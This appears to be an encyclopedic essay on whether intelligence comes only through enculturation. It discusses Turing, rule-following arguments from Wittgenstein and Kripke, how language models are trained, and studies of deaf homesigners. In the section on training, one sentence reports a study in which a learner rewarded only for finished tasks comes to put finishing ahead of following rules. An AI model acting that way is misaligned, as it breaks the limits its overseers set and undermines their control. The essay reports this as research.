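# Can intelligence be acquired only through enculturation? The case from human minds and its consequences for training AI

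## What is the claim that intelligence comes from enculturation?

Enculturation is the process of taking on a community's language, skills, concepts and norms by living in it. Many philosophers, psychologists and sociologists hold that human intelligence comes largely from this process, and some conclude that a machine could become intelligent only by going through something like it. The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. In his view, a man has to spend roughly his first twenty years among other people, absorbing their techniques, and may then make a few discoveries of his own and pass them on. Turing concluded that the human community as a whole, rather than the individual, searches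 for new techniques.

Turing suggested that an infant's cortex is like an "unorganised machine", a network of simple units with random connections, which suitable training can organise, and that engineers might therefore educate a machine. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, interprets the report to mean that intelligence is a potential that shows itself in behaviour only after education. The report went unpublished in Turing's lifetime (*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*), and most readers met the idea in its successor, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing (1950) estimated there that writing a program for an adult mind might take sixty people fifty years, even if they never had to throw anything away. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots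 of blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again.

Turing thought the machine could not be taught exactly as a human child is. It would have no legs for fetching coal, and he worried that the other children would make fun of it at school. But he thought the example of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, showed that education can succeed by almost any means, provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. A machine that only takes in text has communication in one direction, and much of the dispute is now about whether that is enough.

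### Learning to count

Counting is a good test of what culture adds because people have some numerical ability before culture shapes it. Infants and many animals can recognize up to three or four objects at a glance and roughly compare larger groups. New Zealand robins can tell one, two, three and four apart, but beyond four they succeed consistently only when one group is at least twice the size of the other. Pantsar (2019), in *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic*, calls such abilities "proto-arithmetic". He reserves "arithmetic" for systems of number words or symbols that continue by a rule and allow operations such as addition. People do not move from proto-arithmetic to arithmetic just by getting older. The Pirahã of the Amazon have words for roughly "one", "two" and "many", and Pantsar finds nothing to suggest that they have any innate disadvantage in mathematics.

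A child growing up in a counting culture undergoes enculturation. In the United States, children first learn "one, two, three" as a string of words without meanings. They learn what "one" means at about age two or three, then "two", and a year or two later they can use counting to find out how many things there are. Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, studied children of the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, among whom the average child learns "one" only at age five or six. Schooling accounted for much of the difference. Only 4 per cent of the children spoke Spanish well, yet 59 per cent were better at naming numbers in Spanish than in their own language, probably because they had learned the numbers in Spanish at school.

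The process also has lasting effects on how adults think. *Number-action coupling across the lifespan* describes an experiment in which Canadian adults, who count on two hands, were slower to compare numbers that require both hands, while Chinese adults, who count on one hand, showed no such delay.

Socialisation is the same process as enculturation, but the word emphasises conduct, or how people come to act as members of a group expect. A child who learns to count learns to say the words in order, to touch each thing once and to accept correction after skipping one. Usage varies, and Lancaster University's glossary entry *Enculturation* defines enculturation as a process of socialisation that may happen with or without direct teaching. The sociologist Harry Collins uses "socialisation" for the whole process. His *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) divides it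 into a primary stage in the family, where children get their native language and moral code, a secondary stage at school, and a tertiary stage in higher education and specialised work.

Social learning is a broader and less demanding notion. *Predator or provider?*, a study of how animals learn about humans, adopts an earlier definition of it as learning helped by observing or interacting with another individual "or its products". A girl learns socially when she copies her older sister's counting, and alone when she lines up pebbles and notices that there are seven whichever end she starts from. A counting book is harder to classify. The definition seems to include it, since it is somebody's product, but *Learning from others is good, with others is better*, a paper on human learning, gives memorising events from a history book as an example of learning alone. The classification of books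 hardly matters for children, who nearly always have people as well, but it determines whether a machine trained mostly on text has learned socially at all.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, require only that an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the change from that individual, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. Homing pigeons meet these criteria. Experimenters flew pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. After five of these generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had flown alone or with a constant partner.

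One person might well invent tally marks, but is much less likely to invent all the arithmetic in a primary-school textbook, including written numerals and long multiplication.

A child's failure to invent something is weak evidence that humans owe it to cumulative culture, because an adult may still be able to invent it. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes 40 four-year-olds who had to build something very tall. None thought of a tripod, though children of that age could make one after an adult showed them how. An adult alone on a desert island might have thought of it.

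### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that intelligence comes from culture may be making any of three claims, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The developmental claim is that human beings, as they happen to be, need language and culture while growing up to acquire normal human abilities. The constitutive claim is that having concepts and reasons consists partly in being answerable to a community's norms, the standards of conduct that its members share and enforce. If so, no isolated being could have concepts, however clever it was. The participation claim is that a machine must take part in a community, and not only learn from its records, to gain human-like intelligence.

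Each claim can be true while the others are false. The developmental claim, for example, could be like the claim that humans have to get vitamin C from food. Most mammals make their own, so the human need tells us little about what vitamin C is or how another creature might get it. Counting could be similar. Perhaps no child has the time to invent number words, and everyone who counts has needed other people. A machine might still learn to count from textbooks, and a being that came into existence by chance with an adult's brain might know what seven is before it had met anyone.

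Suppose instead that only the constitutive claim is true, and that to mean seven by "seven" is to be open to correction by others who use the word. A castaway could grow up alone and develop every habit and skill that counting takes. When a ship arrives, the crew start to hold the castaway to their standards, and from then on the scratches on the cave wall stand for numbers. The castaway needed a community, but not while growing up. A machine might not have to join one at all, since the human records it learned from might already supply the standards for using words correctly. Many philosophers who hold the constitutive claim would resist this story, but they need a further argument.

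The participation claim can also be true on its own. Even if a bright enough child could invent counting alone and mean something by it, records might still leave out too much for a machine to learn from. Cooks know whether a cracked egg counts towards the dozen, and bus drivers know whether a baby on a lap counts as a passenger, but few of them have written it down. This is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. If a machine can learn it only when colleagues correct its mistakes on the job, then the machine has to take part.

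The claims also differ in what would refute them. One well-documented person who grew up without language or culture and had normal adult abilities would refute the developmental claim in its general form. But the claim needs to be tested one ability at a time, since infants can tell two from three without anyone's help. Exact number is a better candidate for an ability that requires culture. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* cites evidence that it depends on a counting sequence, including studies of deaf people who grew up without a shared sign language.

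No experiment alone could settle the constitutive claim. To refute it, opponents have to describe a solitary being for whom there is a difference between counting correctly and only thinking it has counted correctly. If that description is coherent, the claim is false.

The participation claim would be refuted if a machine learned from records alone and then matched human members of a community on tests that the claim's defenders had accepted in advance. Without that agreement, defenders could answer every success by saying that the machine still does not really understand, and nothing could count against the claim. Today's systems do not test the claim cleanly, because people judge and correct their answers during training.

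### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. It can mean success at a wide range of tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) uses the word roughly this way, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. But "intelligence" can also mean human-like understanding shared with others, such as seeing the point of a remark or giving reasons that other people can take up. A pocket calculator, for example, adds better than any shopkeeper but does not understand what it means to short-change somebody.

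Kabbach similarly distinguishes being smart from being capable of thought, and argues that Turing was interested in thought. Turing told colleagues at Bell Laboratories in 1943 that he wanted only a mediocre brain, something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation, and ordinary human behaviour, including mistakes, helps it succeed. Kabbach adds that the results are meaningful only if judge and contestant have roughly the same idea of what is normal, so the test depends on a particular culture. A machine that lacked that culture could fail the test even if it were superb at mathematics.

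The participation claim is much more plausible about shared understanding than about tasks, since learning to get along with people may well require some dealings with them. For tasks, a defender has to either explain why a machine that can do them must still be missing something, or predict that it won't be able to do them. Bakshi takes the second, bolder option. He argues that general intelligence, even when defined in terms of tasks, has collective preconditions in cultural transmission, institutions and incentives, and that making present systems larger cannot by itself supply them. This is partly a prediction about what larger systems will be able to do, so their performance could refute it.

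Collins is concerned with shared understanding. He treats human intelligence as a property of societies, and individual brains as drawing most of what they know from them. He favours tests in which members of a group question someone who is trying to pass as one of them. Collins and Thorne (2026) apply this view to AI in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* by comparing how language models gather data with how people build knowledge.

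### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and long phase, developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. After "one, two, three", it may at first rate "four" no more likely than "cabbage". The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns to continue text fluently and picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument. Nobody replies to it during this phase. American children also learn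 the list of number words before the meanings, but they have objects and people around them to connect the words to.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training is the later phase that shapes its conduct and skills. Typically, people write examples of good answers, and the network learns to predict them. Raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate "reward model" learns from their choices to score answers, and the developers use its scores to adjust the language model. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as one way of learning the right trade-offs instead of specifying them. Collins considers it a kind of late socialisation. *Reading the Room*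 (2026) objects that such methods aim at a fixed target in the post-training data, while the expectations of real societies keep changing.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. To teach addition this way, a developer has the system attempt many sums, checks the answers, and adjusts the weights to make whatever led to the right answers more probable. Turing described the principle in 1950 and pointed out that "reward" and "punishment" here do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. He also saw that a reward conveys little information. A yes or a no at best halves the possibilities, so finding one word among a thousand takes about ten answers even with ideal questions. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every no. He therefore wanted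 much of the teaching to go through "unemotional" channels, such as a language. A language model gets much of this teaching from pretraining on text, before the rewards begin.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from a person, a program that checks sums, or the rules of a game, so the learning may be social or entirely solitary. Brennan and colleagues use "socialization" only for learning in which the rewards reflect human judgments. In their model, the same kind of learner learns to put finishing the task ahead of following the rules if it practises where only finished tasks earn reward.

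## Why do some philosophers hold that thinking needs a community?

Most arguments for the constitutive claim go back to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what it is to follow a rule. He imagined a pupil who has learned to write number series on command. When told "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

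When the teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way as before. Going over the old examples won't help, because they all fit what he is doing now. He has understood "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000. The teacher can insist that he always meant 1002 to come after 1000, but he wasn't thinking of that step when he gave the order, or of 100036 coming after 100034.

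The teacher could add a second rule that explains how to read the first, but the pupil might read that one oddly too. Wittgenstein drew a paradox from this: if any action can be interpreted as agreeing with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, so nothing really agrees or conflicts with the rule. He thought the paradox came from the mistaken idea that people always grasp a rule by interpreting it. A traveller normally follows a signpost without interpreting it, because she has learned to go the way it points. She counts as following it only because there is a custom of using signposts. If asked to justify each step, she soon runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what she does.

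Customs of this kind depend on people reacting alike. Mathematicians don't quarrel over whether someone has followed a rule, and Wittgenstein believed that language could not work without such agreement. He denied that this makes truth a matter of majority opinion. People who share a language and a way of living can still say false things in that language.

Following a rule must also differ from thinking that one is following it. Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation that has no outward signs and that nobody else could know about. The man fixes the meaning of "S" by concentrating on the sensation. On later days he can check his entries only against his impression that the sensation is the same, so whatever seems right to him is right, and the word "right" loses its use. He might try to check one memory against another, as people do when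 they recall a page of a railway timetable. That works only if the memory of the page can itself be checked. Otherwise, Wittgenstein wrote, it is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

The diary argument is about a private language, one that nobody else could understand. It doesn't apply to a castaway's words for turtles and rain, which a visitor could learn by watching him. Wittgenstein imagined people who talked only to themselves, and he thought an explorer might manage to translate what they said. So the argument does not by itself show that a thinker needs company.

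### Is 68 + 57 equal to 5?

The American philosopher Saul Kripke tried to go further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out, is a sum. Suppose that Ann has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

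x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Ann has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If she meant quus, then 5 is the answer that fits what she meant, and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic admits that it is a wild idea that she meant quus. But if the idea is false, some fact about Ann must make it false, and that fact must also show why she *ought* to say 125, given what she meant.

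Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, lists facts that a speaker might offer to a sceptic who doubts that she means addition by "plus". She could say that she has always used a method, writing the numbers in columns and carrying. But she has carried in only a limited number of sums, and the sceptic can suggest that by "carry" she meant something that changes at 57. She could say that she means whatever her neighbours mean, and that some of them have added 68 and 57 before, but the sceptic can then pick two numbers that nobody has ever added.

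The most popular answer appeals to dispositions. If anyone had asked Ann last year, she would have said 125. Kripke gave three replies. First, people are disposed to make mistakes, and if Ann often forgets to carry, it doesn't follow that she means some function for which her wrong answers are right. Second, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Third, a fact about what she would say doesn't establish what she should say.

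Philosophers still dispute these replies. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a collection introduced by Verheggen, Henry Jackman argues that dispositions to make mistakes are not a problem if meaning depends on a speaker's whole pattern of use rather than on each word separately. If he is right, facts about Ann's own use of words could settle what she meant, and Kripke's reason for bringing in other people would disappear. In the same volume, James Shaw gives the simpler answer that Ann meant addition because it is the most regular way of continuing the good sums that she and other people have done.

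The Wittgenstein of Kripke's book accepts that no fact about Ann will do. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that Ann means plus, and what they gain by saying it. They are entitled to say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they gain a great deal, because it tells them whom they can trade with. A grocer who hands over five apples for a slip marked "five red apples" has reason to think that he and the customer mean the same by "five". With someone who has lived alone since birth, there is nobody to agree or disagree. He says whatever he is inclined to say, and no one is in a position to tell him that he should have said something else. As an argument about communities, it comes to this:

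1. A person means something by a word only if she can use it wrongly even when the use seems right to her.
2. No fact about the person considered alone makes her use right or wrong.
3. Other speakers, and only they, can supply a standard, by accepting or rejecting what she says.
4. So a person considered alone means nothing by her words.

Verheggen points out that Kripke neither endorsed this argument nor claimed that it was exactly Wittgenstein's. The argument concerns a person considered in isolation, so Kripke allowed that visitors could say that a man alone on an island follows rules. They would be applying their own standards to him and, in that sense, taking him into their community.

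### Giving and asking for reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars reached a similar view in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) by asking what it takes to know, just by looking, that something is green. Reliably saying "This is green" in front of green things is not enough, since a thermometer is reliable too. The report must also have authority, so that other people can infer from it that something green is there. The speaker must recognise that authority, which means knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things in normal light. So nobody could know this one fact without knowing others. In Sellars's view, to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

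This seems to lead to a regress. A girl who knows that her reports are reliable must have learned this from earlier cases, and it seems she must already have known in those cases that the thing was green. Sellars replied that her earlier reports need not have been knowledge when she made them. She can now remember them and count them as evidence.

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes how a child gets that far. The child learns to respond to things with words, to move from one sentence to another ("Lightning, so shortly thunder"), and to act on sentences such as "I will now raise my hand". At first the child only conforms to the rules, while its parents know them. Sellars distinguishes rules about what somebody ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. An example of the second kind is that people ought to feel sorrow for a friend whose husband has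 died, though they can't feel it on purpose. Another is that a child ought to say "red" of red things, and the parents follow a matching rule of the first kind, that they ought to bring this about. The child becomes a full member of the community when it can criticise other people's speech and its own.

Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, considers a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts things reliably, but so does a thermostat, and so in a way does iron, which rusts in wet places and not in dry ones. According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from what. It doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", or as ruling out "That's green". He holds that having the concept *red* consists in being able to make such inferences, so nobody can have one concept without having many.

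A castaway, though, could surely refuse to call the same leaf both red and green without anyone's help. Brandom's account brings in other people at a further step. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, holds that to claim something is to commit oneself to it, and that whether the speaker is entitled to the commitment is always open to question. It is hard to see how one person could do this alone. Wittgenstein remarked that a man's right hand can't give his left hand money. The right hand can write a deed of gift and the left hand a receipt, but nothing further comes of it. Perhaps solitary commitments are like that, because the person who made them can always release himself from them. Opponents can answer that some commitments have consequences even when nobody enforces them. For example, a castaway who swims in a bay because he believes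 it has no sharks may be attacked if he is wrong.

### From training to second nature

John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) gives upbringing a larger role. He writes that human beings "are born mere animals" and that they become thinkers mainly by learning a language. He calls what they acquire "second nature", meaning abilities and sensibilities that come from upbringing and work as naturally as inborn ones. Someone who grew up speaking English, for example, cannot hear a shout of "Fire!" as mere noise, although no baby is born hearing it as a warning. McDowell presents second nature as a reminder of something obvious, and he has complained about readers who ask him for a theory of it.

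If infants have no concepts, nobody can explain anything to them, so the first stage of learning looks like drill. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, asks whether drill could ever become understanding. Meredith Williams, a philosopher who develops Wittgenstein's remarks on training, answers that adults treat a child's noises as requests and judgments before the child has mastered the practice, and that this courtesy makes the noises count as requests and judgments. Her answer may explain why people are right to describe a baby's babble as asking for milk, but it doesn't explain why the same courtesy wouldn't lead a parrot to understanding.

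Bakhurst agrees with the philosopher Sebastian Rödl that "training" is a poor description of what goes on between parents and infants. He turns instead to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the American psychologist Michael Tomasello, who both see the child as an active participant. In Vygotsky's example, pointing begins when a baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and an adult takes the movement as a request and brings the toy. In time the baby makes the movement in order to ask. Tomasello finds that children share goals and attention with a particular person from about their first birthday, and are comfortable with the norms of a group by about three. Bakhurst thinks much of this is closer to negotiation than to training.

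Bakhurst concludes that McDowell's picture needs revising but survives. The revision is substantial, because it means an infant brings a good deal to its first conversation, including a readiness to do things with other people. This fits badly with Turing's hope that a child's mind has little mechanism and many blank sheets. If Bakhurst is right, upbringing turns an already unusually sociable animal into a thinker, and it might do nothing for a machine that lacked whatever makes infants sociable.

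### An automaton with guardians

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani tries to imagine the whole process in a machine. An automaton called K develops alongside two automata that can already speak, S and M, which act as its linguistic guardians. K first becomes a CHILD, a term Negarestani borrows from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg. At this stage, K's dealings with the world are bound up with its dealings with the guardians. To become a general intelligence, it then needs an education that makes it better at finding structure in the world and in its own thoughts and actions.

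In the chapter *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, Negarestani admits to "a sleight of hand", because he set out to show how general intelligence could come about but gave K guardians who already had it. He says this is easy to repair by replacing the guardians, S and M, with human beings, but he thinks the repair misses the real task. In his view, language makes general intelligence possible, so the task is to explain language, including how it evolved. No amount of detail about K's schooling would do that. K is also a thought experiment, so its progress is not evidence that a real machine would need guardians, or that guardians would be enough.

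### Could a castaway correct himself?

Suppose a man who has always lived alone cuts a notch in a post for every turtle he catches. He cuts 68 notches one year and 57 the next, and he feels sure that this makes 5 turtles in all. He can check by putting down one pebble for each notch and counting the pebbles. He gets 125, and so discovers his mistake without anyone's help. Wittgenstein's complaint about the remembered timetable does not apply to him, because the notches exist outside his memory and do not change with it.

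Defenders of the constitutive claim can reply that the notches can be read in more than one way. The man might mean something deviant by "count", and if he relies on his own sense of what counting is, then whatever seems right to him is again right. But the English philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out soon after Kripke's book appeared that this reply applies equally to a whole village. A community has done only a finite number of sums, and they all fit some rule like quus. If there is no further standard for its answers, whatever seems right to the community will be right. Blackburn added that a solitary person can interact with his own past self through the signs he has left.

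Other critics questioned whether customs require communities. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that when Wittgenstein called rule-following a practice, he meant that it requires many occasions, but not necessarily many people. Colin McGinn agreed.

Christopher Peacocke and McDowell continued to defend the communal reading. Peacocke argued that only public criteria can separate what is right from what seems right to one person. McDowell rejected Kripke's scepticism altogether, along with the search for facts that would fix an interpretation. He held that following a signpost means acting within a communal custom, and that without the custom a creature only reacts to a post. This describes well how people use signposts, but it does not show that one person's habits, kept up over many years and corrected against notches and pebbles, could never amount to a custom.

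According to Verheggen, philosophers still argue, forty years on, about whether Kripke ruled out a solitary language. The four-step argument, at least, does not seem to rule out the castaway's, because the doubts about his standard apply equally to everybody else's. Defenders of the community requirement can cite Kripke's remark that we take the castaway into our community when we judge that he has counted correctly. But then any creature that people could interpret would belong to a community, and the requirement would exclude very little.

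### Thought before language

Sellars maintained that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts depends on language. This is hard to reconcile with a dog that waits at the door when it hears a particular car, or with infants who can tell two things from three. Defenders usually answer by distinguishing two kinds of mind. Brandom contrasts sentience, which humans share with many other animals, with sapience, which is understanding that uses concepts and reasons. Bakhurst similarly suggests that when McDowell denies thought to infants, he means thought that draws on a network of concepts and includes self-consciousness. Tomasello credits infants and apes with something less demanding, the ability to represent a situation, imagine actions and judge how they would turn out, and Bakhurst sees no reason why McDowell cannot agree.

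The constitutive claim is therefore compatible with the example of the dog, but only in a narrower form. An animal that can work out how to reach food by imagining several ways and choosing the best has much of what most people call intelligence. According to these philosophers, it lacks the ability to give and weigh reasons as reasons.

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the claim by asking how anyone could learn a first language. To learn the word "chair", he argued, a child has to guess which things the word applies to, and then test the guess against what people say. To make the guess, the child must be able to think of chairs. So the child must already have the concept, or simpler concepts from which to build it, and a language can only supply the labels.

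Sellars had warned against picturing the learner this way. Adults, who know their way around a world of objects, colours and kinds, tend to imagine the child as a person lost in a strange forest at night, who can dimly make out what is there and only needs the names. Wittgenstein's account of teaching suggests an alternative. The teacher continues a pattern, the child copies, and the teacher encourages the child or holds it back. The child has to react in suitable ways, but it does not need a hypothesis. Fodor and Ernest Lepore complained, in a passage that Bakhurst reports, that Wittgenstein said "nothing intelligible" about how training could produce learning in a creature without a mind.

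The complaint is partly fair, since saying that children learn by training doesn't explain how training works. But Fodor's argument assumes that all such learning consists of framing and testing hypotheses, and that premise is less secure than it once looked. When a training program adjusts the weights of a neural network, the network's responses change without any step that looks like framing a guess. Fodor could deny that a network acquires concepts in this way, but he would then need an argument about what concepts are, which is the point in dispute. His conclusion also has the awkward implication that every baby is born with enough concepts to build the concept *carburettor*.

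### Who taught the first speakers?

If every thinker needs an upbringing among thinkers, there could never have been a first generation of thinkers. Negarestani's difficulty with K's guardians therefore also applies to prehistory. Sellars's work suggests an answer. He compared a child's trained speech with the dances of bees, which also follow a pattern although no bee intends it. Natural selection produced the pattern in bees, and trainers who know what they want can produce patterns in children. So our ancestors could have had regular ways of calling to one another long before anyone taught them deliberately. Correction could have come later, perhaps only as irritation at a false alarm.

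It would also help if nobody had to be the first to have the whole of language. Sellars held that a child gropes at all parts of language at once and comes to master them together, rather than finishing the words for things before starting on words about words. He was writing about children, but a community's first language could have grown in the same way, with no sharp line between the last generation that only made calls and the first that spoke.

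The objection does less damage to Kripke's argument, which requires other people but not teachers. Two untaught castaways who corrected each other's counting would meet that requirement. The objection is a more serious problem for the view that people become thinkers only when existing thinkers bring them up. The first creatures that could reason must have descended from creatures that could not, so no reasoner could have brought them up. Every child now learns to speak by being brought up by speakers, but the first speakers cannot have learned that way.

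### What the arguments leave open for machines

None of these arguments requires a thinker to be alive. Discussing Sellars's account of observation, Brandom remarks that it makes no essential difference to the account whether something that merely responds to red things is a device or a sentient animal. Both fall short because neither can handle reasons. A device that could do so as well would have what the parrot lacks, and Brandom describes artificial intelligence as the study of which buildable abilities might in principle produce sapience.

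The arguments do make it hard to judge whether a machine is working correctly when it is considered entirely by itself. Suppose a pocket calculator shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. It may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine, and an engineer who traced every circuit would learn why it shows 5 but not which of the two it is. Wittgenstein noticed that people talk about machines as if their future movements were already inside them, and forget that parts can bend, break or melt. Shopkeepers call the calculator broken because they bought it to add. If Kripke's argument works, the calculator has a standard of correctness only through such people, but the same would be true of Ann.

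Philosophers disagree about what a machine would have to do to count as meaning something. On Kripke's account, other speakers may say that a machine means addition by "plus" when its answers agree with theirs often enough. Sellars and Brandom set a higher standard, requiring the machine to recognise why its own reports deserve trust, answer challenges to them, and criticise what it and others say. Whether language models do any of this is disputed. McDowell might add that a machine needs an upbringing, though this cannot be required of every possible thinker, since the first speakers had no earlier speakers to raise them.

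The arguments also give no reason to expect a solitary machine to fail at a task. A system that learned engineering entirely by trial and error, and never had to justify its work to anyone, might still design excellent bridges. Kripke's argument would imply that its symbols meant nothing considered apart from any community, and Brandom's would imply that it had no concept of a bridge unless it could treat one claim as a reason for another.

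## What happens to people who grow up without a shared language?

Researchers can't ethically test the developmental claim by raising children without a language, so they study people who missed out on language through accident or neglect. It is hard to work out what else those people missed.

Feral children are the best-known cases, but they are among the least useful because disability or abuse, rather than a missed chance to learn a language, may explain their difficulties. Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800, learned only a few words in five years of lessons with the physician Jean Itard. Nobody knows what he was like before he lived in the woods, and his family may have abandoned him because he already had a disability. Genie was thirteen when the authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970, and she had spent most of her life tied up in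 a silent room. She later learned many words but little grammar. Her father had also beaten her and fed her badly, which could have harmed her mind in ways unrelated to language. There is no comparison group for either child, and a suitable one is hard to imagine.

Homesigners provide much better evidence. They are deaf people who cannot hear the speech around them, have never learned a conventional sign language, and communicate through gestures they make up at home. Unlike Genie, they usually grow up in families that look after them, and many have jobs and friends as adults.

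Much of the research took place in Nicaragua, where deaf children had few chances to meet until a school for special education opened in 1977. *The Emergence of Natural Language Quantification* (Kocab et al., 2022) describes how a first group of about 50 began to develop a language there. New children arrived each year, learned the language and made it more complex. Researchers call the founders of Nicaraguan Sign Language the first cohort and those who joined in its second decade the second cohort. So the country has some deaf adults with no shared language, some with a very young one and some with a richer one, all living in much the same culture.

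### Exact number

In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four Nicaraguan homesigners in their twenties, none of whom had attended school regularly. They compared the homesigners with four unschooled hearing Nicaraguans and two deaf people fluent in American Sign Language. The homesigners were used to dealing with numbers in daily life. All four could identify banknotes and judge their relative value, and three did better than chance on every money task, such as comparing nine 10-unit coins with a 100-unit bill.

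The homesigners did much worse when the task didn't involve money. In one set of tasks, the experimenter put down some poker chips or knocked on the participant's fist, and the participant had to respond with the same number of chips or knocks. The homesigners were right 93 per cent of the time with one, two or three items, but only 33 per cent of the time with more than three. On those larger sets, the hearing adults were right 91 per cent of the time and the signers 94 per cent. The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close. One homesigner, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers.

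Another task helps explain the gap. The experimenter showed cards with up to 20 items and asked how many there were. With unlimited time, the homesigners gave the exact number for 44 per cent of the sets larger than three, and both comparison groups did far better. When the card was visible for only a second or two, too briefly for anyone to count, the homesigners scored 31 per cent and the hearing adults 34 per cent. The hearing adults did better with unlimited time because they knew how to count, not because they were better at estimating.

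The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size and that a gesture for it can become wrong. In a further task, the experimenter put some objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or did something irrelevant, such as stirring them. The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97 per cent of trials when the number stayed the same, and never when it changed. But they lacked a dependable way of finding a set's size. They sometimes matched their fingers to chips they could see, but none of them used their fingers to keep track of knocks.

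Adults whose languages lack exact number words have similar difficulties. The Mundurukú, who like the Pirahã live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact words for numbers above five. According to Spaepen and colleagues, earlier studies found that both peoples could match larger sets reliably only when they could see both rows and pair the items off. Missing words might explain this, but so might a way of life in which exact numbers seldom matter. The homesigners are evidence against the second explanation, because they had trouble even though they handled money and lived among people who count.

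Four people is a small sample, though, and they lacked a whole language, not only its number words. Hearing people also show this pattern when they cannot use their number words. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) gave English-speaking adults similar matching tasks while they also did a verbal task that prevented them from counting in words. The adults estimated instead, much as the Pirahã do. They still had their approximate sense of number after years of counting, and counting was a second method that they could use only when words were available.

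Theorists disagree about where that method comes from. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, contrasts Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman's view that evolution gave humans the natural numbers with Susan Carey's view that they are a product of cultural history. Spelke herself proposes that children discover them while learning a language, as they master nouns, number words and the rules for combining them. The homesigners' understanding of the box task gives Gallistel and Gelman's view some support, but an inborn system of exact numbers should have helped them match chips and knocks more accurately. The results don't decide between Carey and Spelke, because the homesigners had neither a count list nor a conventional grammar. Spaepen and colleagues also leave open whether a tally system, written numerals or an abacus could have worked without any spoken or signed words. The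 homesigners would still have had to learn such a system from someone or invent one, and none of these four had invented one.

### Other people's false beliefs

A person who understands false belief can predict that someone else will act on a mistaken belief. Psychologists treat this as a milestone in a child's "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what other people think and want. Most tests involve a story, which would be unfair to someone without a language. For *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) therefore used a test that participants could learn by taking part.

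Each participant saw three plates, with one, two and four cookies, and chose the best plate. Everyone chose the plate of four and then found that its cookies were ceramic fakes. The participant could then earn a small sum by predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate of four, since the newcomer had no reason to suspect that the cookies were fake. In a second version, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the matchbox with something to light or with a lock.

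None of the four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, passed either version. Of six first-cohort signers, three passed with the cookies and one with the matchbox. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, four passed with the cookies and three with the matchbox. The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would choose as they would, now that they knew what was fake and what was in the box.

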